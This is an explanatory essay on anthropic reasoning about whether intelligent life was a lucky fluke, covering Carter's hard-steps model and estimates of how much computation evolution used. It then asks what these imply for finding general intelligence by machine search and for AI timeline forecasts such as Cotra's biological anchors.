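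The self-sampling assumption tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, meaning the set of observers they count as comparable to themselves. Let the class be all intelligent beings that evolved. On Easy, 100% of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, and on Rare, 100% of them do too. Bayes's rule then gives

P(Easy, given what we see) = (1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 50%

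which is what the person thought at the start. The physicist Brandon Carter reasoned in this way about the origin of life in 1983, and *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) sets out Carter's argument with the same formula.

The self-indication assumption adds that observers should take their own existence as evidence that there are many observers, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it predicts in their situation. If all civilisations are about the same size, Easy predicts five billion times as many observers as Rare, so its odds relative to Rare are multiplied by five billion.

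| | Easy | Rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance per suitable planet | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Planets with intelligence, out of 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| Probability before counting our existence | 50% | 50% |
| Probability with self-sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Probability with self-indication | 99.99999998% | 0.00000002% |

Even someone who began a million times more confident in Rare would end up favouring Easy by 5,000 to 1 under self-indication.

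### Why the two assumptions disagree

The disagreement is about whether existing is like being picked in a draw. In another of Shulman's examples, a radio station flips a coin, then calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Someone whose phone rings should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Both assumptions give this answer, because the people who aren't called also exist, and the person could have been one of them. Self-indication treats being born like getting the call, while self-sampling holds that nobody was waiting to be born, so no one corresponds to the people who weren't called.

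Each assumption has awkward results. Under self-indication, anyone who gives any probability to an infinite universe full of observers like us must become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, object that self-indication would also favour a bizarre theory on which every planet has an absurd number of copies on "other planes", because the copies would contain so many people; astronomical observation could hardly refute such a theory.

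Self-sampling depends on who belongs to the reference class. If the class included every worm on every planet with life, intelligent beings would be a far smaller share of it on Rare than on Easy, and self-sampling would favour Easy by about the same factor of five billion. The assumption doesn't require leaving out worms, though it's natural to do so because they can't ask the question.

The astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire rejects Carter's reasoning on different grounds. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), he argues that Earth began as an ordinary lifeless planet, so what happened next is a fair sample of what happens on such planets. Applied to intelligence, this would again favour Easy by five billion to one. But a fair sample would have to be chosen without knowing how it turned out. We study Earth's history because we live here, and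 we couldn't have lived on a planet where intelligence never evolved.

The same paper adds that life on Earth is a single data point and can't support strong conclusions, but how strong the evidence is depends on which hypotheses are being compared. If Whitmire is right about sampling, one success is overwhelming evidence against a chance of one in ten billion, but it favours a chance of one in two over one in ten by only five to one.

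Self-indication doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of anyone else in the sky. Shulman and Bostrom think self-indication allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who accepts self-indication can therefore stop worrying that evolution succeeded by an extreme fluke, while others still need evidence from what happened on Earth.

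### Carter's puzzle about timing

Carter noticed that intelligent life took about as long to evolve as the total time Earth will be habitable. Humans appeared roughly 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. How fast life evolves has little to do with how fast the Sun brightens, so the average time evolution needs to produce intelligence might have been a million years or a trillion trillion years.

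If evolution usually took a million years to produce intelligent life, people would probably find themselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about five billion, the match with the Sun's lifetime would be a strange coincidence. Carter thought it most likely that evolution usually needs far longer than any planet stays habitable. Intelligent life would then evolve on very few planets, and often near the end of the time available.

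Carter proposed that evolution would be so slow because it has to pass a few hard steps, each of which would usually not happen within a planet's habitable lifetime. Suppose one such step takes 100 billion years on average, and planets stay habitable for 5 billion. About 5% of planets will pass it in time, after 2.5 billion years on average. If the step takes 100 trillion years on average, only 0.005% of planets will pass it, but still after about 2.5 billion years on average. Someone on a planet that passed the step can't tell these cases apart by looking at when it happened.

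With several hard steps in a row, the dates on successful planets behave like random cuts in a stick. If n cuts fall anywhere on a stick of length T, they leave n + 1 pieces, and every piece has the same average length:

average gap between steps = average time left after the last step = T ÷ (n + 1)

Four hard steps in 5.5 billion years would come about 1.1 billion years apart, with 1.1 billion years left over.

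The gaps between steps stay equal on average even if some steps are far harder than others. Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. With unlimited time, the locks would take on average from a hundredth of an hour to 100 hours each. In one successful run, the three hardest locks took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, although the hardest normally takes 100 times as long as the third hardest. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an average time of a million years would take much the same time in successful runs.

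### How many hard steps fit Earth's history?

If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and has one billion left, then n + 1 should be about 5.5, which gives four or five hard steps. Carter originally expected Earth to last as long as the Sun, about 10 billion years, and so allowed only one or two. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, estimate that photosynthetic life could survive for another 1.8 billion years. That would make the habitable window 6.3 billion years. Since 6.3 ÷ 1.8 is 3.5, the best estimate would fall to two or three hard steps.

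Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, also estimates two or three hard steps, after subtracting time for delays. The bacteria that first released oxygen evolved hundreds of millions of years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex cells took more than a billion years to diversify into algae, fungi and animals. If delays like these took up 1.5 billion of the 5.5 billion years, that leaves 4 billion for the hard steps, and one billion of those are still to come. Four intervals of a billion years each would mean three steps between them.

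These estimates are very rough, because steps that occur at random times are rarely evenly spaced. But the timing makes a large number of steps unlikely. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through a window of 5.5 billion years, and if n steps fall at random times in that window, the chance that all of them fall in the first 80% is 0.8ⁿ. That is 33% for five steps, 21% for seven, about 1% for twenty, and two in ten billion for a hundred. So human intelligence almost certainly isn't the product of hundreds of separate flukes, at least if they had to happen one after another.

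The timing also limits how much luck there can have been since human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last has only just happened. Each of the other four could have fallen anywhere in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the last six million is about

4 × 6 million ÷ 4.5 billion = 0.5%

Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that at most one hard step has probably happened since the split. Human intelligence could still come from a single core that natural selection found by luck, but if it comes from several hundred adaptations since then, selection must have found nearly all of them without remarkable luck.

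### How unlikely could the steps have been?

Counting the steps doesn't show how hard each one was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate this from the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction and intelligence. Because they assumed no knowledge of even the order of magnitude of each transition's average waiting time, they gave every factor of ten the same probability, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to ten billion billion years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates, and corrected for the fact that nobody could have observed a failure.

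In a model with only two steps, the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence, the starting assumptions gave a 42% probability that Earth had at least a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. Including the dates when these steps happened reduced that probability to about 3%. In a model that also included the origin of eukaryotes, the dates reduced it from 27% to 0.2%. The paper concludes that intelligent life is probably exceptionally rare and that humans may be alone in the observable universe.

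Much of this result comes from the wide starting range. The dates are strong evidence against average waits much shorter than a billion years, because such steps would have happened sooner. The remaining range spans about ten factors of ten, less than one of which falls within Earth's habitable lifetime. The dates provide little evidence for distinguishing among the longer waits, because on planets where a step happens, its timing looks much the same whether the average wait is 100 billion years or ten billion billion.

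Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how far someone would have to shorten the range of average waits to reach a different conclusion. In a three-step model, the range would have to end at 40 billion years or less before even 10% of the probability went to Earth having had a better than one-in-ten chance. They consider that limit unreasonably low. They take enormous waits seriously because a transition might need many particular parts at once. If it needs N yes-or-no features to be right and gets no benefit until all of them are, a random combination has a one in 2ᴺ chance of working. But nobody has shown that any of the four transitions was all-or-nothing in this way, and a biologist who expects partial versions to help would have good reason to start with a narrower range.

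### A slow planet instead of an unlikely species

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that no hard steps are needed. They propose that humans appeared late because Earth couldn't support them any earlier. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% as much oxygen as the air now contains. The air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. An open fire needs about 88% of the present level.

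They also question whether a transition that seems to have happened once must be improbable. Whatever evolves first may take all the available space and prevent anything similar from evolving later. Or something may evolve several times and leave only one line of survivors. For example, plants descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had captured a different one about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out long ago, nobody would know about the second capture.

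Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They admit that it fits well with the even spacing of the usual candidates for hard steps (life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans), which came on average 0.84 billion years apart. Watson considers this spacing a reason to keep the model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tried a version in which intelligence became possible only after oxygen rose and vertebrates reached land. This made faster rates more likely, but chances below one in a trillion still had over 60% of the probability.

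The slow buildup of oxygen only partly solves Carter's puzzle, because it doesn't explain why the buildup took four billion years on a planet that is habitable for about five and a half billion. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may build up faster on other planets. They accept that if its rise on Earth was unlikely, there would be geological hard steps instead of biological ones. They hope telescopes will show which is right, since oxygen-rich air should be common on old Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps.

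Earth may have been lucky to produce intelligent life, but that luck counts against a machine search only if it was needed to find the design of an intelligent brain. Engineers don't have to repeat the first cell, the rise of oxygen or the evolution of sex to build a computer. If all the luck came before the first nervous systems, intelligent life could be extremely rare in the universe even though brains were easy to improve once they existed.

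### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Other clever animals show which steps in our evolution are unlikely to have depended on that luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Our ancestors split from those of crows about 300 million years ago, and from those of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants also use tools, and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

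When lineages evolve the same ability independently, biologists call it convergent evolution. The selection effect guarantees that people will find a line of increasingly clever animals leading to themselves, but it doesn't explain why octopuses became clever too. If getting from a worm to an animal with a brain like a crow's took one-in-a-billion luck, nearly all observers would live on planets where only their own ancestors had done it.

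Suppose, for example, that someone starts with a 20% probability that the extreme luck came before nervous systems, 20% that it came between worms and crow-like brains, 20% that it came between apes and humans, and 40% that there was none. The evidence from clever animals practically eliminates the second possibility, so the other three rise to 25%, 25% and 50%. Luck before nervous systems doesn't matter to engineers, so the probability that luck in brain design could hinder them falls from 40% to 25%.

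Shulman and Bostrom are cautious about drawing conclusions from these animals. Octopus and crow brains may work in ways that evolution can't extend to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can't grow into a scientist. All these animals also inherited neurons, and perhaps some less obvious feature that made large brains possible, from the same ancestor. Eyes similarly evolved in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. Crows and elephants may also have benefited from the same more recent luck, such as the asteroid impact that killed off the large dinosaurs.

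The dates of evolutionary events would not reveal one kind of luck. Suppose several designs for a nervous system were easy to find, but only one could lead to human-level intelligence, and whichever evolved first took over the planet. Most planets would get stuck with a bad design. On the lucky ones, intelligence would evolve without a long wait to suggest that it had been improbable. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers might reach similar dead ends, but that people are better than evolution at abandoning a design and trying another.

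### The last step is still open

Convergent evolution can't show how hard it is to get from a crow's or an ape's intelligence to a human's, because only one surviving lineage has done it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this may be only weak evidence that the step is hard. Humans now occupy the place of the dominant tool-user, and every other member of the human family has died out, so the first species to succeed may usually prevent a second. Mills and colleagues think human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among human relatives, including Neanderthals.

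However, humans can't have stopped crows or elephants from evolving human-level intelligence before they did. If the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence were very easy, some other lineage might have taken it long ago. How surprising it is that none did depends on how long animals have been as clever as crows, which nobody knows.

The most recent case for a hard step here is about language. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that life had to pass two exceptional barriers, the genetic code and symbolic language. In both, a code is useless without something to read it, and the reader depends on the code. For example, genes specify the proteins that cells use to read genes. They conjecture that the code, the reader and the feedback between them have to fit together at the same time, and that a population that strays slightly from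 the narrow path towards this falls back to a simpler state.

The argument that evolution needed extraordinary luck seems more convincing for genes than for words. A group with twenty words for food and danger already benefits, and children who learn them a little faster benefit more, so natural selection could have improved language gradually. Even if language did take extraordinary luck, machines need not repeat it, because people have already invented language and can supply as much text as a machine needs.

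### One hard module, found by luck

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a LessWrong post, describes in more detail how luck could have produced a core of general intelligence. It conjectures that the time needed to find a generally intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length, so that any realistic search would fail. Evolution also had limited resources, so if the conjecture is right, it succeeded on Earth only through extreme luck, in a universe big enough for that to happen somewhere.

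The author divides human intelligence into an easy module, E, which natural selection can improve in the usual way, and a hard module, H, which it can't find except by luck. Human ancestors would have evolved as follows:

1. An early version of E works together with h, a crude substitute for H that copes with a narrow range of problems.
2. In an ape much like a chimpanzee, H appears through sheer luck and replaces h.
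3. Natural selection quickly adapts E to make good use of H, and modern humans result.

The model explains how a hard step could come just before a burst of rapid evolution. It also fits the estimate of at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees. If it were true, engineers couldn't expect to find H by searching. They would have to copy it from the human brain, and could then improve only E.

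If evolution found H by luck, H was probably compact. Suppose H needed 40 yes-or-no features to be right before any of them helped. A random combination would succeed about once in a trillion tries, and each further feature would halve the odds. So on most planets where evolution found such a module by luck, it would be close to the smallest one that works.

The model would be in doubt if human ancestors had acquired some other necessary trait only shortly before H, because H would then have followed suspiciously fast for something so improbable. The best candidate for such a trait was hands, which the author dated to about 100 million years ago. Earth will have trees for roughly another 600 million years, and compared with that, 100 million years didn't seem short enough to rule the model out.

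The argument's weak point is its conjecture about exponential difficulty. One commenter replied that a problem can be intractable in general but easy at the size that matters, and the author agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even so. The commenter also thought that many of the same arguments would apply to chess and object recognition, which machines could already do. The author answered that those programs are narrow, whereas a general intelligence would be a "magic wand" for every problem. But people can't solve every problem either, so human-level intelligence might be tractable even if a perfect problem-solver were not. Another commenter thought that chimpanzees already had too much self-awareness and problem-solving ability for the hard step to have come after them. The author admitted not being very confident about where that step was, and later called the post's treatment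 of observation selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified".

No observation so far rules out the model. But there is little reason to believe it without the conjecture, because a series of useful improvements to an ape's brain would explain the same history without requiring extraordinary luck.

### What a lucky step would cost a machine search

Extreme luck seriously threatens the claim that search can find the core, but only if self-indication is wrong and the luck affected the design of brains. The luck would have to have occurred either in the evolution from apes to humans or in the origin of something that all clever animals inherited. Nobody can currently rule this out. The selection effect removes evidence that the core is easy to find, without providing evidence that it is hard to find.

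How much harm such luck would do depends on its size. Suppose the step from ape to human had a chance of one in ten billion in the six million years after the split from chimpanzees. A search that could begin with an ape-like mind would have to repeat those six million years about ten billion times, but it wouldn't have to repeat the history of life. Shulman and Bostrom's rough counts allow for fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all living humans before farming, and about 10²⁵ in all animals at any one time. If human ancestors never had more than that, and animals evolved for a billion years, the share of all neural activity that took place in human ancestors was at most

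(10¹⁸ × 6 million years) ÷ (10²⁵ × 1 billion years) = 6 in 10 billion

Ten billion repetitions would therefore take up to about six times as much neural activity as the whole of animal evolution. That search would require enormous computing power, but it might still be feasible for anyone who already had enough to repeat evolution once. If the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no feasible number of repetitions would help.

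These odds apply to mutations in ape DNA, and a machine search varies different things and scores them differently. If several mutations are useless until they occur together, the corresponding changes to a network might still each reduce its error when gradient descent makes them. Conversely, a step that was easy for evolution might be hard for a machine search.

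## How much searching did evolution do, and could computers repeat it?

The best-known estimate of the computation that animal evolution used is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. It comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra was trying to forecast when anyone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered six hypotheses, each of which based the computation needed for training on a biological quantity.

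The hypothesis with the lowest compute estimate counted the brain activity of one person growing up, which is 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years). This covers only inner learning. The evolution anchor also covers the outer search, because it counts all neural computation from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Cotra gave the first hypothesis a 5% chance of being about right and the evolution anchor 10%, and put most of the remaining probability on figures in between.

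### Rebuilding the figure

Cotra multiplied three rough numbers:

seconds of evolution × animals alive at any time × operations per second in each animal

= 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The first nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split from other complex life, which Cotra dated to about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶. A few lines later she wrote of about a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. These differences matter little because the other two numbers are far less certain.

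Cotra based her estimate of the number of animals on nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive today, and she assumed that the average animal in history was about as simple as a nematode and that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time. The best-studied nematode has roughly 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse performs about one operation a second, the worm performs about 10⁴ operations a second.

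Leaving out humans makes little difference. Seven billion people perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a second, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and for nearly all of history there were far fewer people or none. Leaving out other animals could matter more. Shulman and Bostrom use a deliberately high count of 10²⁵ neurons. Insects have about a tenth of these, and the rest is an allowance for other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's worms have only about 3 × 10²³ in total. If every neuron performed as many operations a second as a worm's, the larger count would raise the total number of operations to about 3 × 10⁴². But most of these animals belonged to lineages that never led to humans, and a search for human-level intelligence might not need them.

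Cotra thought engineers could probably improve on evolution, but she didn't lower the figure to reflect this, partly to make up for things she hadn't counted, such as the forerunners of true neurons and the computation needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals.

### Counting neurons, sunlight and atoms

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 2012 and got a much wider range, because nobody knows how detailed a simulated neuron has to be. A very coarse model needs about one operation per neuron per second, and a very detailed one needs about ten billion. They imagined running a billion years of evolution in a single year, so a computer would have to simulate a billion seconds every second:

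10²⁵ neurons × (1 to 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom gave the lower end as 10³¹, which doesn't follow from their own inputs. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply the record by about 10¹⁵, to 10³¹, which would still be a thousand times too slow for even the coarsest simulation of neurons. They concluded that another century of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, wouldn't be enough to rerun evolution directly.

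In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt started from energy instead, an idea they took from Ege Erdil, who treated the whole Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and Erdil worked down from that limit to about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt assumed that evolution got no more computation from each joule of energy than people do. Calculating this efficiency first from the calories a person eats and then from the energy the brain alone uses gave upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses were roughly a thousand times lower than these bounds.

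The agreement with Cotra is weaker support than it looks. A human body uses about 100 joules a second, so if its brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 10¹³ operations per joule. At that rate, the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ joules Earth receives each year would yield 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP over a billion years. The published calorie figure is about two million times lower, so it must rest on further assumptions, presumably about how little of the energy went into processing information. Estimates of what a human brain computes also range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ operations a second. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that their conversion from energy to computation may be fundamentally flawed.

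*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* objects to counting only neurons. Natural selection changes DNA, and an animal's thoughts affect its DNA's future only by helping it survive and reproduce, as its heart and gut also do. The essay therefore counts atoms:

10²⁸ atoms per person × 10¹⁰ people × 10⁶ for other life and the surroundings × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰

This allows one operation per atom per second. The essay prints the total as 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt corrected.

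| What the estimate counts | FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Nervous systems of 10²¹ worms | 10⁴¹ |
| 10²⁵ neurons, from coarse to very detailed | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Sunlight, at a human body's efficiency | at most 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Sunlight, at a human brain's efficiency | at most 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Sunlight, working down from the physical limit | 10⁴⁵ |
| Every atom of living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

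Evolution tests whole organisms, as the essay says, but someone rerunning it only needs to find out which brains do better. That shouldn't require tracking every atom in an animal's liver, just as a flight simulator can test pilots without tracking every molecule of air.

### A world for the animals to live in

A brain-only count leaves out the bodies and surroundings that a computer would also have to simulate, since neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches. Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's estimate, and Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the extra computation. Running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, so running it for all of animal evolution would take 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A simulation of Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both totals are negligible next to the 10⁴¹ operations in Cotra's estimate.

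But one copy of Minecraft can't hold 10²¹ animals. If every worm needed its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or 50 million times Cotra's figure. A shared world would take much less computation. Doubling Cotra's estimate would leave 10²⁵ operations a second to simulate the surroundings, enough to run a copy of Minecraft for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface.

How rich the world has to be therefore matters more than whether the estimate includes one. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. They would prefer artificial tests that reward abstract reasoning, and they note that AI programs already learn in very simple worlds, such as games and symbolic mathematics. Their view seems plausible, though nobody has evolved a general intelligence in such a world. Robots could use the real world, which wouldn't need to be simulated,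 but they would have to operate in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think important steps might then take millions of years.

### Would anything evolve?

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen broadly accepts that people with enough computation could find general intelligence by running a very large artificial evolution. But he expects the first attempts to produce almost nothing. Either life would never get started, or the creatures would not get far beyond the abilities programmers had built into them. The programmers could simulate physics in more detail, or search through many possible worlds for one where something interesting happens, but both would require more computation.

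Small experiments fit this expectation. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world of short computer programs that copied themselves and competed for processor time. Parasites that copied themselves using other programs' instructions soon evolved, but nothing like the growing complexity of animals followed. Tierra used a tiny fraction of evolution's computation, so it can't show that a far larger run would stall too.

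Programmers would also have to decide what could vary, because a search can't find a design that they have left out. Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, points out that evolution searched over complicated patterns of wiring, different rules for how neurons affect each other, and ways for a brain to rewire itself during life. Lin thinks this range of designs was much larger than the range of AI designs in 2020, and that nobody knows how to specify it.

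Animal breeders succeed without understanding any of this, but evolution has already built up useful variation in the animals they start with. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI researchers have nothing comparable to select from. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers could mutate and recombine working copies of human brains.

Benson-Tilsen also objects that evolution took a long time because each generation had to follow the one before. If there was one generation a year for 600 million years, a computer that simulated each generation in a second would need 19 years, and one that took a minute would need over a thousand. More computers would allow larger populations but wouldn't shorten the sequence. Clever shortcuts might, but he would count those as the kind of new idea that is missing.

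### How wasteful was natural selection?

Much of evolution's computation may have been unnecessary for producing intelligence, because evolution was not directed toward it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a cleverer animal may need more food and take longer to mature, and that learning is of little use to an animal that will probably die young. A lot of selection went into other things, such as the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, because it has no record of what has already failed.

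Evolution also loses good mutations by chance. In the standard model, a new mutation whose carriers leave 1% more offspring has about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. Otherwise it dies out, usually within a few generations, because its few carriers were unlucky. An engineer could test the same improvement repeatedly and keep it. Cotra adds that the number of animals depended on how many the environment could feed, and was probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

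Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and saw no good way to narrow this down. A reduction of 15 powers of ten would bring Cotra's figure down to 10²⁶.

Cotra cited what machines had already learned as evidence that training them takes far less computation than evolution did. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. By her count, all animals together perform that many operations in a hundredth of a second. If machine training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. This is good evidence that gradient descent learns some skills far more efficiently than evolution did. It's weaker evidence about general intelligence, because AlphaStar could only play StarCraft.

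### The gap between evolution and present training

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year, which are much more general systems, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Ten times more would hardly matter here, since Cotra's figure is 10¹⁵ (a million billion) times larger than 10²⁶. On her count, training such a model takes as much computation as ten seconds of animal evolution.

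If these models are generally intelligent, then people have already run a search that found general intelligence with a feasible amount of computation, and the evolution anchor was far too high an estimate of the computation needed. The training figure leaves out failed experiments and earlier models, but even a thousand times more computation for those would leave the total below the evolution anchor by a factor of 10¹¹ or more. However, the models learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved. Their success would therefore show that a species that already has general intelligence, and has written a great deal down, can reach it in machines with relatively little computation, but not that a search starting from worms could do the same.

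If the models aren't generally intelligent, that is little evidence about what larger searches would find, because nearly all of the range up to 10⁴¹ operations remains untried. Someone could still reasonably doubt that the missing ability depends on computation at all. A system trained with as much computation as evolution used in ten seconds can write working software, which no animal learned to do in the first 600 million years, so an operation in training clearly doesn't add the same amount of ability as an operation in a worm.

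### What became of the forecast

Cotra's six hypotheses together implied a 50% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by the early 2050s. The evolution anchor alone would have put that date at around 2090. By 2022, Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

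The main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't work directly on reducing the computation needed for something that nobody had built. Alexander puts her assumption at about 30% a year and the actual rate at about 200%. Over six years, methods would become 5 times more efficient at the first rate and 700 times more efficient at the second. Image recognition was a poor guide because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements there.

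Useful computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year when growth in spending and hardware is included, while the model had assumed 3.6. John Crox put the newer numbers into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

The evolution anchor had little to do with the error. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if it uses only a middle anchor based on a human brain doing tasks that last hours or days. (He gives the evolution figure as 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's report has 10⁴¹.) Yudkowsky had rejected all these biological estimates. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s, though not because of the new kind of AI design Yudkowsky had in mind.

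Faster algorithmic progress narrows the gap with evolution, because Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations was based on the methods of 2020. If methods have become 700 times more efficient, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 achieve as much as 7 × 10²⁸ did in 2020, and the gap falls to a factor of about 10¹². But those gains came from training neural networks, and they may not reduce the computation needed to simulate worms and the mud they live in. Rerunning evolution directly is still far from feasible. At roughly a trillion operations per joule, about the efficiency of current AI chips, 10⁴¹ operations would use as much electricity as the world would generate in a billion years at today's rate.

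### An upper bound on what?

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but defended the whole method as a way to set limits on AI forecasts. People often use the evolution anchor as the upper limit, because engineers should need no more computation than evolution did. Cotra, however, thought there was about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more, and said she could understand someone who put it at 25%, but not at 50% or higher.

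The anchor is an upper bound on computation only if several assumptions hold. Brain activity must be a fair measure of the work that mattered, and simulating a good enough world for the creatures must take little more computation than simulating their brains. Evolution must not have been unusually lucky (Erdil allowed up to a factor of a million for that). Programmers must also know how to set up a search that keeps making progress. This last assumption matters more than the exact exponent, because without that knowledge no amount of computation is certain to be enough.

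The anchor is not an upper bound on how long people will take to build a general intelligence. They could have a large enough computer for decades without knowing what to run on it, or they could find a method that needs less computation long before anyone builds such a computer. Since nobody can run 10⁴¹ operations, any machine search that succeeds soon will have to use far less computation than evolution's did, and we can't infer from the size of evolution's search whether a much smaller one would work.

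## Does evolution tell engineers how to find general intelligence?

Benson-Tilsen accepts that evolution shows general intelligence to be possible, but thinks people can learn very little from this about how to build it. In his 2025 debate with Demski, he argued that people have few of the algorithmic ideas a strong mind needs for learning and reasoning, such as gradient descent or probability. Evolution's search for these ideas had very rich feedback, because a genetic change counted as an improvement only if the brain that grew from it did well after years of seeing, acting and thinking.

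He sees no reason to assume that today's methods happen to include all the ideas AGI needs, just as a pile of steel doesn't form a bridge by chance. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and another 40% to 45% over the following 45 years, but warned that these were rough guesses. Demski had put the chance at about 60% by 2030.

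Benson-Tilsen often hears that AGI could arrive at any time because the old obstacles are gone. He answers that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing stops it; someone has to work out a structure that will. He gives a similar answer to people who think AI needs only one more ingredient, such as memory or self-play. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against copies of itself. Evolution also used self-play in a loose sense, since animals competed with their own kind, but Benson-Tilsen thinks that evolution's version, like children's play, had far more structure than a board game against a copy. An engineer who concludes from biology that self-play works still has to invent most of the method.

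Benson-Tilsen has a similar objection to an argument of Shulman's. Shulman noted that the computation people use for AI has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history, so they are moving quickly through the range of amounts that might be enough for general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument works only if every necessary input is growing, and that the number of people thinking deeply and originally about intelligence has grown much less. He adds that extra people can't do much to speed up a series of insights that each depend on the last.

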